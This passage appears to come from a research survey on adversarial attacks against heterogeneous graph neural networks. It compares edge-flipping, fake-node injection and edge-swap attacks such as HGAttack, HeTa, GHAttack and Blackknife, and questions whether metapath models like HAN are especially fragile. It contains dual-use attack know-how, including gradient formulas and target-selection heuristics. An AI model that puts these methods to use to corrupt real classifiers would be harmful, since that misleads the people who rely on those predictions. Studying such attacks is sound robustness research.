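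Writing the model with full adjacency matrices solves this but takes a lot of memory. DBLP has 26,128 nodes, so a full matrix has 683 million entries. At four bytes each, they take up 2.7 GB, and the gradient needs as much again. Zhao and colleagues tried FGA, a gradient attack for homogeneous graphs, with a GCN that ignored node types. The attack ran out of memory on DBLP with a 16 GB graphics card. Using one matrix per relation takes much less memory because it leaves out impossible pairs, such as an author and a term. The three relation matrices for DBLP have 169 million entries in total, about a quarter as many as the full matrix.

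The other difficulty is that FGA ranks all edges together, although an author edge and a subject edge may affect the victim very differently. With five changes per target on IMDB, FGA left the Micro-F1 of HGT at 61%, while the attack that Zhao and colleagues designed for heterogeneous graphs cut it to 14%. FGA was more effective against SimpleHGN on ACM, where it cut Micro-F1 from 90% to 28%.

An attacker can also run a homogeneous method on one relation at a time and keep the relation that works best. Li and colleagues measured how much this restriction weakens an attack by comparing two versions of their own attack that differed only in whether they could change several relations. Averaged over ten victim models, the restricted version reduced Micro-F1 to 41.6% on ACM and 21.7% on IMDB, while the full version reduced it to 36.1% and 15.0%. The gap was only one point when the targets were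 DBLP authors, because they have edges only to papers and access to the other relations adds little.

### Tracing gradients back through a projection

Zhang and colleagues turn the heterogeneous graph into a single projection and use a GCN on it as the surrogate. The attacker has to choose the relation in advance. The released code, BUPT-GAMMA's *RoHe*, uses DeepRobust, a library of attacks on graph networks. It demonstrates the attack on 100 targets, whereas the paper used 500. Later studies rerun this attack as a baseline, which Zhao and colleagues call "HG Baseline", Li and colleagues call "FGSM" and *HeTa* calls "RoHe-attack".

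Zhao and colleagues criticise attacks that use only one projection, because the best edge to change may belong to a relation that the projection leaves out. Their attack, HGAttack, trains a two-layer GCN on each of several projections and combines the outputs through attention over the metapaths. On the ACM dataset, the metapath PAP covers the paper–author relation and PSP covers paper–subject.

An attacker can add an author to a paper but cannot directly link two papers, so the gradient has to reach the original edges. For PAP, the projection is $A_{PA}A_{PA}^{\top}$. If $G$ holds the derivative of the loss for each link in the projection, the chain rule gives

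$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A_{PA}}=(G+G^{\top})A_{PA}$$

The entry for p1 and a3 is therefore a sum over all of a3's papers, with one term for each link that the false edge would create. The terms add up to a high score if all 63 papers push the prediction the same way, but partly cancel if the papers come from several fields. Hubs whose papers concentrate in one wrong class therefore tend to score highest. On ACM, nearly all the nodes that HGAttack chose had unusually many edges.

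HGAttack compares edges across relations by multiplying each edge's derivative by the norm of its relation's gradient matrix. Suppose the best author edge has a derivative of 0.5 in a matrix with norm 2, and the best subject edge has a derivative of 0.8 in a matrix with norm 1. The subject edge would rank first by derivative alone, but the author edge ranks first after weighting, with a score of 1.0 against 0.8.

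The evidence for this weighting is mixed. On IMDB, with five changes, the weighting lowered the victim's Micro-F1 from 24.0% to 14.2%, but with a single change the unweighted version did more damage, leaving 18.4% instead of 25.2%. On DBLP the weighting should make no difference, because every edge at an author belongs to the same relation, so all their scores are multiplied by the same factor and their order stays the same. The two versions still differed by up to two points there, which is a rough indication of the noise.

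The published algorithm picks the edge with the largest absolute score without checking whether flipping it would raise or lower the loss, so as written it can add an edge that helps the target.

This could explain an odd result. Zhao and colleagues made three changes per ACM paper and examined the resulting metapath neighbours. As expected, 90% of those reached through authors had a different label from the target. But only 2% of those reached through subjects did, compared with 34% in the clean graph. They conclude that the attack works by breaking the original label pattern, in whichever direction. The averages also fit two other explanations. The absolute-value rule may have added harmless subjects, or the attack may have deleted subjects that supported the correct label.

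### Attacking relation by relation with fake nodes

*HeTa* chooses the relation before it chooses the edge. Its starting point is an experiment on ACM in which removing the author–paper edges hurt every HGNN tested more than removing any other relation, by up to 23.6%, while removing the paper–term edges cost at most 2.8%. If different models depend on the same relations, an attack on those relations should transfer between models. The surrogate is accordingly very simple, with one learned weight $\mu_r$ per relation:

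$$H^{(l)}=\sigma\left(\Big(\sum_r\mu_r\hat A_r\Big)H^{(l-1)}\right),\qquad\sum_r\mu_r=1$$

where $\hat A_r$ is the relation's matrix with the GCN's normalisation. The attack goes after the relation with the largest weight, divides that weight by 1.8, and repeats. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it would attack the relations in the order 1, 2, 1, 3.

At each step the attacker injects a new node, such as an invented author or paper, with features generated by a small neural network. The attacker provisionally connects it to every node of the matching type, computes the gradient for each connection, and keeps the four or five connections whose gradients have the largest absolute values. Someone who can register accounts or submit records may find this easier than editing the edges of existing nodes.

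The budget covers the whole test set, unlike the per-target limit $\Delta$. An injection rate of 1% on ACM means about 109 fake nodes and 545 edges, which together should lower overall test accuracy. The setting is grey-box by the definitions used here, since the attacker has the whole graph, although *HeTa* calls it black-box because the attacker has no access to the victim model. The loss as written also uses the true labels of the test nodes.

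*HeTa* also derives which real nodes are easiest to damage. After simplification, the gradient for connecting a fake node to a real one scales as $\lambda^{-3/2}$, where $\lambda$ is the real node's degree, so nodes with few edges are the most vulnerable. This agrees with the $1/d$ limit on a false author's share in the random walk. A simplified attack that only connected the fake nodes to low-degree nodes did more damage than the full method in five of twelve combinations of dataset and victim model. Much of the effect may therefore come from picking easy targets, which an attacker who needs to change one particular prediction cannot do.

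The method took only 1.0 minute on IMDB, 1.2 minutes on ACM and 3.8 minutes on a version of Freebase with 43,954 nodes. To move from ACM to IMDB, the attacker can keep the trained feature generators and retrain just the surrogate.

Shang and colleagues also aim to lower overall accuracy. *HeTa* describes their method as a global attack that uses edge attention to guide its choice of edges.

### Training a generator for thousands of targets

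HGAttack solves a new optimisation problem for each target, whereas Li and colleagues' GHAttack trains a neural network once to propose changes for any target. In this network, an HGT computes a vector for every node. An output layer with separate weights for each relation then uses the vectors of two nodes to compute a probability $\phi$ of flipping the edge between them.

Training minimises the margin loss plus a penalty for exceeding the budget. A random yes-or-no decision has no gradient, so the method replaces it with a number between 0 and 1, a technique known as the Gumbel-softmax trick:

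$$S=\operatorname{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\log\frac{\phi}{1-\phi}+\log\frac{U}{1-U}}{\tau}\right)$$

$U$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and the temperature $\tau$ falls from 1 to 0.01 during training. With $\phi=0.9$ and $U=0.5$, $S$ is 0.90 at $\tau=1$ and almost exactly 1 at $\tau=0.1$. So training begins with soft changes that are easy to optimise and ends with changes close to real edge flips.

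Li and colleagues also shorten the list of candidate edges. Their version of ACM has 8,994 nodes and thus about 40 million pairs of nodes. They consider only adding edges at the target and deleting edges in its neighbourhood, which leaves at most 21,954 candidates even if the neighbourhood is the whole graph. On a version of Freebase with 12 million nodes, they consider deletions only within two steps of the target and sample a tenth of the possible additions.

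GHAttack then scores the plausibility of each proposed addition with a separate HGT, trained to predict links in the same graph, and rejects any new edge that scores below 0.8. This is meant to prevent changes such as placing a paper on medieval literature at a machine learning conference. GHAttack does not check deletions, because real graphs often lack edges that should exist. The check makes new edges statistically similar to existing ones, but it does not test whether a person would find them convincing.

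GHAttack is much faster than HGAttack and Zhang and colleagues' attack. In Li and colleagues' measurements on DBLP, HGAttack took about 47 hours to attack 13,128 papers, or 13 seconds each. Zhang and colleagues' attack took 3.6 hours, and GHAttack took 28 minutes, or about an eighth of a second per paper. On the large Freebase graph, HGAttack took 52 hours for 8,967 targets and GHAttack took 82 minutes, while Zhang and colleagues' attack ran out of memory.

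These figures exclude the generator's training time and depend on Li and colleagues' own implementation of HGAttack. They matter most for attacks on many targets, because 13 seconds per target is no obstacle to an attacker with only a few.

Attackers can also use reinforcement learning, which doesn't require gradients. An agent changes an edge, observes the effect on the prediction, and receives a reward when the prediction becomes wrong. RL-S2V does this on homogeneous graphs. In Li and colleagues' tests, it was the weakest of the methods that train a model in advance, which they attributed to its poor use of the victim model's gradients. The number of possible actions is also a problem, since there are thousands for a single paper node in the ACM dataset. HeteroKRLAttack (2024) applies reinforcement learning to heterogeneous graphs and reduces the number of edges the agent has to compare.

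### Swapping edges with only a local view

All the gradient attacks above require the complete graph. *Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker sees only the edges attached to the targets. The attacker also has the features of the targets, their neighbours and a limited set of candidates for new connections, but does not know what else those nodes connect to. The attack never queries the victim model.

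Blackknife pools the visible edges of all its targets and trains one surrogate similar to RGCN on them. It then gives every possible change a strength $s_i$ between 0 and 1. If $b_i$ is 1 for an existing edge and 0 for a missing one, the edge has the weight

$$w_i=b_i+(1-2b_i)s_i$$

Raising $s_i$ therefore gradually removes an existing edge or adds a missing one. The attack adjusts these strengths with gradient steps, then converts the strongest ones into swaps. Each swap deletes one edge and adds another of the same relation, so a paper with two authors and one subject still has two authors and one subject afterwards.

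A swap that keeps the paper's degree constant can still have a large effect. If the attacker replaces p1's real author a2 with a3, the false papers get 63/65 (97%) of the weight in HAN when features are identical. In the random walk, their share is 49%, compared with 33% when the attacker only adds a3, because the swap also removes genuine evidence. Three swaps can replace the whole author list of a typical ACM paper. Each swap also changes the degrees of the two authors involved, since a2 loses a paper and a3 gains one.

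Two further terms discourage suspicious changes. One penalises replacing a neighbour with one whose features are less similar to the target's. The other uses a classifier trained to distinguish clean neighbourhoods from altered ones, and rewards changes that it classifies as clean. Gao and colleagues alternate between updating the attack and updating the classifier. Stronger penalties often make the attack harder to detect but less successful.

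With only a local view, the attacker cannot see how many papers a candidate author has written, so it cannot deliberately select hubs. Blackknife still had the highest mean success rate in 41 of 45 comparisons with other attacks. It may pick hubs by accident, but an attacker evidently does not need to look for them.

As a baseline, three random swaps per target made roughly 32% of HGT's correct predictions wrong on ACM, 39% on IMDB and 41% on DBLP. Optimised swaps raised these figures to 84%, 63% and 69%. A sizeable part of the damage on IMDB and DBLP therefore comes simply from replacing several of a node's few neighbours.

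*Blackknife*'s attacker knows less about the graph than HGAttack's, but more about the targets. Gao and colleagues attack 10% of the nodes of the classified type and train the surrogate on the true labels of all these targets. HGAttack uses only the training labels and, for the targets, the surrogate's predictions. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply when the attacker can observe only a few targets.

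An attack can also choose edges without using labels. *Unsupervised Heterogeneous Graph Rewriting Attack via Node Clustering* (2024) targets models pre-trained on unlabelled graphs. Its surrogate uses contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar vectors to different views of the same node. The attack groups the nodes of the clean graph into clusters, treats the clusters as labels, and rewrites edges to disrupt the clusters. It works for both evasion and poisoning. Its success on a classification task presumably depends on how well the clusters match the real classes, because moving a node to another cluster doesn't necessarily change its label.

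The main gradient-based methods compare as follows:

| Attack | Attacker's knowledge | Permitted changes | Surrogate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Whole graph, training labels | Edges of one chosen relation | GCN on one projection | 3.6 hours for 13,128 targets |
| HGAttack | Whole graph, training labels | Edges at the target, in any of its relations | One GCN per projection, with attention over metapaths | About 47 hours for the same targets |
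| *HeTa* | Whole graph, labels | New nodes with four or five edges each | GCN with one weight per relation | 1 to 4 minutes per graph |
| GHAttack | Whole graph, training labels; also the victim in white-box tests | New edges at the target, deletions in its neighbourhood | Any HGNN | 28 minutes for the same targets, plus training |
| Blackknife | Edges, features and labels of a batch of targets | Swaps within one relation at the target | RGCN-style model | One shared surrogate, no queries |

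### A surrogate favours victims that resemble it

Edge changes chosen using a surrogate model harm the victim model only to the extent that the two share weaknesses, so the measured loss in accuracy depends on both how fragile the victim is and how closely it resembles the surrogate.

The small graph shows how this can change the attacker's choice. Suppose the attacker can give p1 one of two false authors. Author X has 63 other papers, of which 42 are from the wrong field (−1) and 21 from p1's own (+1). Author Y has only three other papers, all from the wrong field. A HAN-like model averages all metapath neighbours equally, while an RGCN-like model follows the random walk:

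| False author | HAN-like average | Random-walk average |
|---|---|---|
| X | −0.27 | +0.56 |
| Y | 0.00 | +0.50 |

An attacker using the HAN-like surrogate picks edge X, which harms the random-walk model less than edge Y would. Testing both models on X would make the random-walk model look more robust than it is, because the attacker never searched for the edge that harms that model most.

This concern applies directly to HGAttack. Zhao and colleagues designed its surrogate to resemble the models they wanted to attack, and its structure is close to HAN's. If HAN loses more accuracy than HGT under this attack, that resemblance may explain some of the difference. Blackknife's surrogate follows one edge at a time, so any bias would be in the opposite direction.

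In Li and colleagues' experiments, attacks were weaker when transferred to models they were not designed against. When GHAttack had access to each victim on ACM, the average Micro-F1 fell to 36.1%. When it trained on one model and attacked the others, the average was 48.0%. For HGAttack the figures were 37.0% and 51.3%. The choice of surrogate made a large difference. With GHAttack, the other models averaged 40.6% when the changes were designed against GTN, but 67.0% when they were designed against a defended version of HAN. The surrogate Zhao and colleagues built for HGAttack lowered the average by less than three points on every dataset, compared with using an existing HGNN.

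Attacks can also transfer less well from the surrogate as the budget grows. On ACM, HGAttack reduced HAN's Micro-F1 to 13.8% with three changes but only to 19.6% with five. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the additional edges exploited features of the surrogate that HAN does not share. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that GHAttack transfers better because its generator has to find patterns that work for many targets, whereas HGAttack fits its changes to one target and one surrogate.

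A fair comparison of two victim models therefore needs either surrogates from both model families or a white-box attack on each victim. White-box attacks avoid surrogate bias because they use each victim's own gradients. Their success still depends on how well the optimiser works on each architecture, so a model that withstands one white-box attack may fail under a better one.

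## Are metapath-based models more exposed than other models?

Metapath-based models can be compared with homogeneous models, such as GCN, or with one-hop typed models, such as RGCN and HGT. Zhang and colleagues made only the first comparison, and later studies made only the second.

### The only test against an ordinary GCN

On ACM, Zhang and colleagues found that the same attack cost a GCN about 3 points of accuracy and cost HAN, MAGNN and GTN about 28 points on average. They do not give the budget for this comparison, but it was probably one false edge. In their main results, a single edge cost the three HGNNs 25 points on average, and three edges cost them 45. Those results give the following Micro-F1 scores, in percent:

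| Dataset | Model | No attack | 1 edge | 3 edges | 5 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | HAN | 92.6 | 52.8 | 33.0 | 24.0 |
| ACM | MAGNN | 92.6 | 71.1 | 64.7 | 58.9 |
| ACM | GTN | 93.2 | 78.6 | 46.6 | 30.2 |
| DBLP | HAN | 94.2 | 33.2 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| DBLP | MAGNN | 92.0 | 62.0 | 49.4 | 41.6 |
| DBLP | GTN | 94.6 | 56.4 | 20.0 | 12.8 |

HAN was always the weakest of the three. With a budget of one edge on ACM, the models rank in the same order as in the small graph, where the full equations gave the false nodes 95% of the total weight in HAN, 62% in MAGNN and 46% in GTN. On DBLP, and with larger budgets on ACM, GTN did worse than MAGNN. This may be because the attack suited GTN better, since GTN ends with a GCN on a graph much like a projection, and Zhao and colleagues describe the attack's surrogate in the same way.

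The 3-point loss is harder to interpret because it depends on which graph the GCN received. In the small example, the false papers get about 19% of a GCN's weight on the original graph but at least 84% on the PAP projection. Zhang and colleagues call their GCN "asymmetrically normalized", which usually means dividing each row of the adjacency matrix by its sum. Their explanatory diagram shows the original graph, but the main text of their paper gives no other details of the set-up. The code that BUPT-GAMMA released lists attack notebooks only for HAN and its defended version, so it doesn't show which graph the GCN received either.

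The GCN's loss of only 3 points suggests that it ran on the original graph. On the projection, it would have weighted the false papers much as HAN does and should have lost far more. If it did run on the original graph, the experiment shows the advantage of keeping the author node between two papers, not that ignoring types makes a model robust.

The test may also have been too easy for the GCN. If Zhang and colleagues found the false edges with a GCN on a projection, those edges were the most harmful for that model, and a GCN on the original graph may have different weak points. An attack that used the gradients of the GCN under test might have lowered its score by more than 3 points.

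Four later attack studies (Zhao et al., Li et al., Gao et al. and *HeTa*) do not test their attacks on GCN or GAT. The claim that metapath-based models are more fragile than homogeneous ones therefore rests on this one test on one dataset.

Two of the later victim models, SimpleHGN (an extended GAT) and RE-GNN, are close to homogeneous models. When Zhao and colleagues reran Zhang and colleagues' attack on ACM with one edge per target, SimpleHGN lost 18 points and HAN lost 31. RE-GNN adapts homogeneous networks to typed graphs by adding relation embeddings. Blackknife had a lower success rate against RE-GNN than against its other four victims on every dataset and at every budget, but the rate was only 2 to 12 points lower than against HAN. The near-homogeneous model did better in both comparisons, though by much less than the 25-point gap that Zhang and colleagues reported between GCN and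 the HGNNs.

### HAN against one-hop typed models with one false edge

Zhao and colleagues attacked HAN, HGT and SimpleHGN with the same 500 targets per dataset. With a single change per target, HGAttack altered their Micro-F1 as follows:

| Dataset | HAN | HGT | SimpleHGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 91.2 → 16.2 | 92.2 → 79.4 | 90.2 → 65.4 |
| DBLP | 93.2 → 38.2 | 94.0 → 69.4 | 94.2 → 71.0 |
| IMDB | 59.0 → 27.6 | 61.0 → 25.2 | 59.8 → 28.0 |

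On ACM, HAN lost 75 points, three times as many as SimpleHGN and nearly six times as many as HGT. This left HAN at 16%, whereas random guessing among three classes would be right about a third of the time, so the false edge was steering it towards a wrong class. On DBLP, HAN lost more than twice as many points as either of the other models.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that HAN is the least robust of the three models and attribute this to enlargement. Their IMDB results do not fit that conclusion. The three models' scores under attack are within three points of each other, and with 500 targets each score has a standard error of about two points, so the test detects no difference between the models.

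The one-hop typed models also behave differently from each other. With five changes per target on ACM, SimpleHGN fell to 10.4%, below HAN's 19.6%, while HGT, the other one-hop typed model, stayed at 57.8%. A result for HGT alone would therefore be a poor guide to one-hop typed models as a whole.

### Five changes with full access to the victim

Li and colleagues tested ten HGNNs in the white-box setting, with five changes per target. Under GHAttack on ACM, SimpleHGN scored 17.7%, HAN 18.1%, RGCN 31.9%, HGT 50.3% and GTN 57.2%. HAN was again among the weakest, but so was SimpleHGN, which uses no metapaths. GTN, which learns its own metapaths, was the most robust of the five.

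This order doesn't depend on GHAttack. Li and colleagues also tested HGAttack and HSA, giving both attacks direct access to each victim model. HSA needs no metapaths. On ACM, the five models came out in the same order under both attacks, from SimpleHGN as the weakest to GTN as the strongest. HGAttack cut SimpleHGN to 9.7% and HAN to 17.4%.

Grouped by their use of metapaths, and without the defended version of HAN, Li and colleagues' victims had the following average Micro-F1 after GHAttack:

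| Dataset | Explicit (HAN, HAGNN) | Implicit (GTN, HetSANN, MHNF) | None (RGCN, HGT, SimpleHGN, AGAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 25.8 | 34.4 | 30.8 |
| IMDB | 14.0 | 15.7 | 10.1 |
| DBLP, classifying papers | 9.0 | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| DBLP, classifying authors | 17.1 | 14.9 | 15.9 |
| Freebase | 24.1 | 21.9 | 20.1 |

Before the attack, the group averages were within two points of each other on every dataset. Afterwards, ACM was the only dataset on which the models with explicit metapaths scored lower on average than the models without metapaths. The groups are small, and scores vary more within them than between them. On ACM, for example, the four models without metapaths range from 17.7% to 50.3%.

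Zhang and colleagues' own attack can reverse their ranking of the models. When Li and colleagues aimed it directly at each victim on ACM, RGCN fell to 41.5%, compared with 51.6% for HAN and 74.4% for GTN.

### Fake nodes and swapped edges

When *HeTa* injected fake nodes amounting to 1% of the ACM graph, HAN lost 35 points, SimpleHGN 24, RGCN 13 and HGT 11. The next table shows the Micro-F1 of each victim at an injection rate of 5%, for the full attack and for the simplified version that connects fake nodes to low-degree nodes:

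| Dataset | Condition | HAN | HGT | SimpleHGN | RGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | No attack | 90 | 91 | 94 | 88 |
| ACM | Full attack | 34 | 69 | 35 | 56 |
| ACM | Low-degree version | 42 | 62 | 56 | 50 |
| DBLP | No attack | 93 | 91 | 93 | 91 |
| DBLP | Full attack | 50 | 74 | 65 | 54 |
| DBLP | Low-degree version | 91 | 72 | 37 | 37 |
| IMDB | No attack | 54 | 56 | 59 | 52 |
| IMDB | Full attack | 29 | 46 | 35 | 32 |
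| IMDB | Low-degree version | 31 | 51 | 37 | 41 |

Under the full attack, HAN scored lowest on all three datasets. On ACM, however, SimpleHGN scored only one point higher and had lost slightly more from its higher starting score. HGT was again the most robust.

The low-degree version gave a different result on DBLP. It barely affected HAN, which kept 91%, while SimpleHGN and RGCN both fell to 37%. The way HAN uses the graph may explain this. Each fake node connects to real nodes of a single type, so a fake paper linked to five authors has no conference or terms. It therefore changes only APA and creates no routes along APCPA or APTPA. HAN also doesn't use the features of the papers in the middle of its metapaths, whereas RGCN and SimpleHGN use the fake paper's features directly. If most of the fake nodes were papers, most of the attack would not have reached HAN. Skipping the nodes in between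 magnifies the effect of some false edges, but it can also prevent a fake node from affecting the model.

Blackknife's edge swaps had the following success rates, in percent:

| Dataset | Swaps | HAN | HGT | SimpleHGN | RE-GNN | SeHGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACM | 1 | 35.2 | 33.0 | 31.5 | 23.5 | 39.3 |
| ACM | 3 | 76.3 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 74.2 | 75.5 |
| DBLP | 1 | 42.5 | 42.8 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 57.8 |
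| DBLP | 3 | 72.5 | 69.0 | 67.5 | 66.5 | 72.8 |
| IMDB | 1 | 49.8 | 44.8 | 46.8 | 41.7 | 46.8 |
| IMDB | 3 | 60.2 | 63.0 | 59.8 | 53.8 | 69.5 |

HAN does not stand out under this attack. After one swap, the attack's success rate against HAN is within five points of its rates against HGT and SimpleHGN on every dataset. After three swaps on ACM, HAN is the most robust of the three. The attack has the highest success rate of all against HGT, which withstood the other attacks on ACM better than HAN or SimpleHGN.

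### Does the surrogate decide the ranking?

Zhao and colleagues ran three attacks on the same victims, which makes it possible to see how the losses change with the surrogate. On ACM, one changed edge cost each model this many points of Micro-F1:

| Attack | Surrogate | HAN | SimpleHGN | HGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGAttack | GCNs on several projections, with attention over metapaths | 75.0 | 24.8 | 12.8 |
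| Zhang and colleagues' attack | GCN on one projection | 30.6 | 18.2 | 8.0 |
| FGA | GCN on the full graph, ignoring types | 15.0 | 15.2 | 2.6 |

The more closely the surrogate resembles HAN, the more performance HAN loses relative to other models. When the surrogate works on the original graph, HAN and SimpleHGN lose the same amount. Blackknife fits this pattern, since its surrogate follows one edge at a time and it reports little difference between HAN and the one-hop typed models. The white-box tests also fit, because they select edges using each model's own gradients, and HAN and SimpleHGN lose almost the same amount.

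However, the surrogate's resemblance to HAN cannot fully explain HAN's losses. *HeTa* uses a surrogate that passes messages along actual edges and has no metapaths, yet HAN still lost the most on ACM at 1% injection. The three attacks in the table also pick different nodes. Zhao and colleagues report that FGA connected targets to low-degree nodes more often than the other two did. A surrogate built on projections favours hubs, which also harm HAN most. Its resemblance to HAN is thus partly how the attack finds a real weakness.

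On ACM, the finding that HGT is robust holds more consistently across surrogates than the finding that HAN is weak. HGT's score fell less than HAN's and SimpleHGN's under all three attacks, in the white-box tests, and under *HeTa*. But this robustness may be specific to ACM, because GHAttack cut HGT's score on IMDB to 7.0%, the lowest of any victim model there.

### Budgets larger than a node's real connections

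In the small graph, one prolific false author gives the false papers 95% of the weight in HAN and 33% in a random walk. With five such authors, the shares rise to 99% and 70%. The gap between HAN and one-hop typed models should therefore be large at a budget of one and small at a budget of five.

HGAttack's results on ACM follow this pattern when HAN is compared with SimpleHGN. HAN was 49 points behind SimpleHGN with one change and 9 points behind with three, but 9 points ahead with five. On DBLP, HAN's deficit shrank from 33 points with one change to 7 with five.

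Li and colleagues' white-box tests are weak evidence against the claim that metapaths enlarge the effect of an attack. Five changes are more than the number of edges that an average ACM paper or an average film has. In Zhao and colleagues' version of IMDB, an average film is linked to one director and three actors. Most models also end up below 20% on IMDB and DBLP, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

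Blackknife's results at one swap are harder to reconcile with a large general gap. One swap leaves most of a typical target's real connections in place, yet HAN is only two to four points more vulnerable than HGT and SimpleHGN on ACM. This is probably because the false authors Blackknife adds tend to have few papers. The attack has no access to authors' paper counts, and the average ACM author in Zhao and colleagues' version has fewer than two papers. If a false author has one other paper, the earlier calculation gives that paper 25% of the weight in HAN and 17% in the walk, a much smaller difference than for a hub. Blackknife's results therefore show how the models respond to ordinary false neighbours, whose few connections leave little room for enlargement.

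None of these studies reports a white-box attack on HAN, RGCN and a GCN that uses one false edge and the same graph for all three. Such a test would remove the bias of the surrogate and keep the budget small enough to show a difference between the models.

### The same attack gives different results in different studies

Results can differ more between experimental set-ups than between models. Zhang and colleagues report that their attack reduces HAN to 24.0% on ACM with five edges. The same attack leaves HAN at 50.2% in Zhao and colleagues' tests and at 51.6% in Li and colleagues' tests.

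The discrepancy is even larger for HGAttack. Gao and colleagues used it as a baseline and allowed it two edge changes for every Blackknife swap. The table compares its success rates on ACM in their study with those that follow from Zhao and colleagues' Micro-F1 scores, assuming that no wrong prediction became right:

| Study | Edge changes allowed | HAN | HGT | SimpleHGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 1 | 82% | 14% | 27% |
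| Gao and colleagues | 2 | 19% | 17% | 18% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 5 | 79% | 37% | 88% |
| Gao and colleagues | 6 | 43% | 41% | 43% |

HGAttack did far worse against HAN and SimpleHGN in Gao and colleagues' study than in the original study, despite the larger budget, but about equally well against HGT. HAN showed no special weakness in the later study. The success rate against HAN also fell on DBLP, from 59% with one change in the original study to 31% with two changes in the later one, and on IMDB, from 53% to 23%.

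Neither explanation of HAN's weakness easily accounts for the difference between the two studies. HGAttack's surrogate resembles HAN in both, so resemblance alone cannot explain why the gap is large in one and absent in the other. If HAN were always the easiest model to attack through hubs, the gap should have appeared in both.

A restriction on which edges the attacker can add could explain the change. In Gao and colleagues' set-up, the attacker can connect a target only to the 5% of nodes of each type whose features are closest to those of the target's existing neighbours. If the target is a data-mining paper, this would rule out most of the prolific authors in wireless communication, who are the hubs that would harm HAN most. Gao and colleagues say that all the attacks made the same number of edge changes, but they do not make clear whether this restriction also applied to the baselines.

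The data also differ, since Gao and colleagues' version of ACM has 11,252 nodes and Zhao and colleagues' has 8,994. Implementation may matter too, because researchers usually have less experience with a baseline than its inventors do. Baseline results may also be unstable. In the same study, GHAttack's success rate against HAN with six changes on ACM averaged 30%, with a standard deviation of 23 points over three runs. Gao and colleagues' results are thus more useful for comparing Blackknife's victims with each other than for judging how strong HGAttack is.

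### Do attackers prefer hubs?

Zhang and colleagues observed that attackers tend to connect the target to hubs, and based their explanation on this. Zhao and colleagues checked the claim by measuring the share of nodes selected by HGAttack that had a degree above the 90th percentile. It was 99.9% on ACM, 45.7% on IMDB and 18.6% on DBLP. They conclude that attacks on heterogeneous graphs show no clear tendency to select hubs, and they question whether hubs are especially harmful.

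The figures support a weaker conclusion, that HGAttack picked high-degree nodes more often than chance on all three datasets, but overwhelmingly so only on ACM. At most a tenth of nodes can lie above the 90th percentile, so random selection would produce a share of about 10% or less. HGAttack picked high-degree nodes at least four times as often as that on IMDB and nearly twice as often on DBLP.

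Even on ACM, the 99.9% partly reflects how the graph is built. The threshold for a high-degree node there is three, and the average subject has 53 papers, so almost any subject counts as one, whether or not the attack favors such nodes. Only the attack's choices among authors can show a real preference for high-degree nodes, and Zhao and colleagues do not report these separately.

On DBLP, the count has little to do with how many authors a false edge brings in under APA. The targets are authors, who connect only to papers, and the threshold for a high-degree paper is 11. The average paper has 1.4 authors, one conference and six terms, so a paper usually passes the threshold because it has many terms. The large hubs are the conferences, which are one step beyond the false edge.

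This would make the DBLP figure consistent with enlargement. In the earlier example of an author with five papers at one conference, a false paper from another conference of equal size accounted for half of HAN's weight but only a sixth of a random walk's. The average DBLP author also has about five papers, so one would expect a much larger loss for HAN, even though HGAttack mostly chose papers of ordinary degree.

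This explanation is an inference, and HGAttack's design limits how much evidence its choice of papers can provide. Zhao and colleagues pair each metapath in the surrogate with one relation and compute that relation's gradient through the metapath. On DBLP, the author–paper relation is paired with APA, so the attack probably selected papers without using information about their conferences. Conference hubs may still have amplified the damage. Attacking two versions of HAN on DBLP, one with only APA and the other with all three metapaths, could test this. If conferences are responsible, the APA-only version should lose much less performance.

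IMDB, by contrast, has few hubs at any distance. The average director has two films and the average actor 2.4, and both metapaths, MDM and MAM, have only one node in the middle. Enlargement should therefore be small on IMDB, and HAN lost no more there than the other models did. Under one-edge HGAttack, HAN lost 56 points more than the average of HGT and SimpleHGN on ACM and 31 more on DBLP, which both have large hubs, but about 2 points less on IMDB. Enlargement would produce this pattern, but three datasets are too few to rule out other causes.

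### Hubs or wrong labels?

Zhao and colleagues propose that attacks succeed by disrupting the normal pattern of labels. For each metapath, they measured the share of nodes behind the target's neighbours that have a different label from the target, on the clean graph and among the connections that each attack created with three changes. The average shares, in percent, were:

| Metapath | Clean graph | FGA | Zhang and colleagues' attack | HGAttack |
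|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP (ACM) | 7.0 | 70.3 | 72.5 | 89.7 |
| PSP (ACM) | 33.9 | 0.9 | not reported | 2.3 |
| MDM (IMDB) | 10.9 | 11.9 | 61.9 | 58.7 |
| MAM (IMDB) | 36.8 | 26.9 | not reported | 18.6 |
| APA (DBLP) | 1.1 | out of memory | 61.2 | 59.4 |

The labels of the nodes that an attack brings in clearly matter. On IMDB, the directors that FGA added brought in films of a different genre from the target about as rarely as real directors do, and HAN's Micro-F1 after one change was 59.4%, almost the same as before the attack. The two attacks whose added directors brought in mostly films of other genres were far more effective.

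The scores of about 60% on DBLP may understate how consistently the attacks chose wrong labels, because the definition does not exclude the target itself. If a false paper has one real author, adding the target gives it two, so only half of its authors differ from the target even when the real author works in a different field. With 1.4 real authors per paper, the score would be around 58% if every real author had a different label, which is close to what both attacks achieved.

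But wrong labels do not explain the difference between HAN and the other models on ACM. FGA and HGAttack both connected ACM papers to authors who worked mostly in other fields, with scores of 70% and 90% respectively. Going from FGA to HGAttack raised HAN's one-edge loss by 60 points, compared with about 10 points for HGT and SimpleHGN. HGAttack's greater use of hubs is a plausible reason for the additional 50 points. The label and hub explanations are compatible, since a prolific author does the most damage when nearly all their papers belong to the same wrong class.

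SeHGNN offers a more direct test because it uses metapaths but weights the neighbours by transition probabilities. If enlargement were the main source of weakness, SeHGNN should be clearly more robust than HAN. On DBLP it was, at least against HGAttack. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the attack with six changes succeeded against 23% of SeHGNN's correct predictions and 39% of HAN's. On ACM the result was the opposite, with HGAttack succeeding 77% of the time against SeHGNN and 19% against HAN after only two changes.

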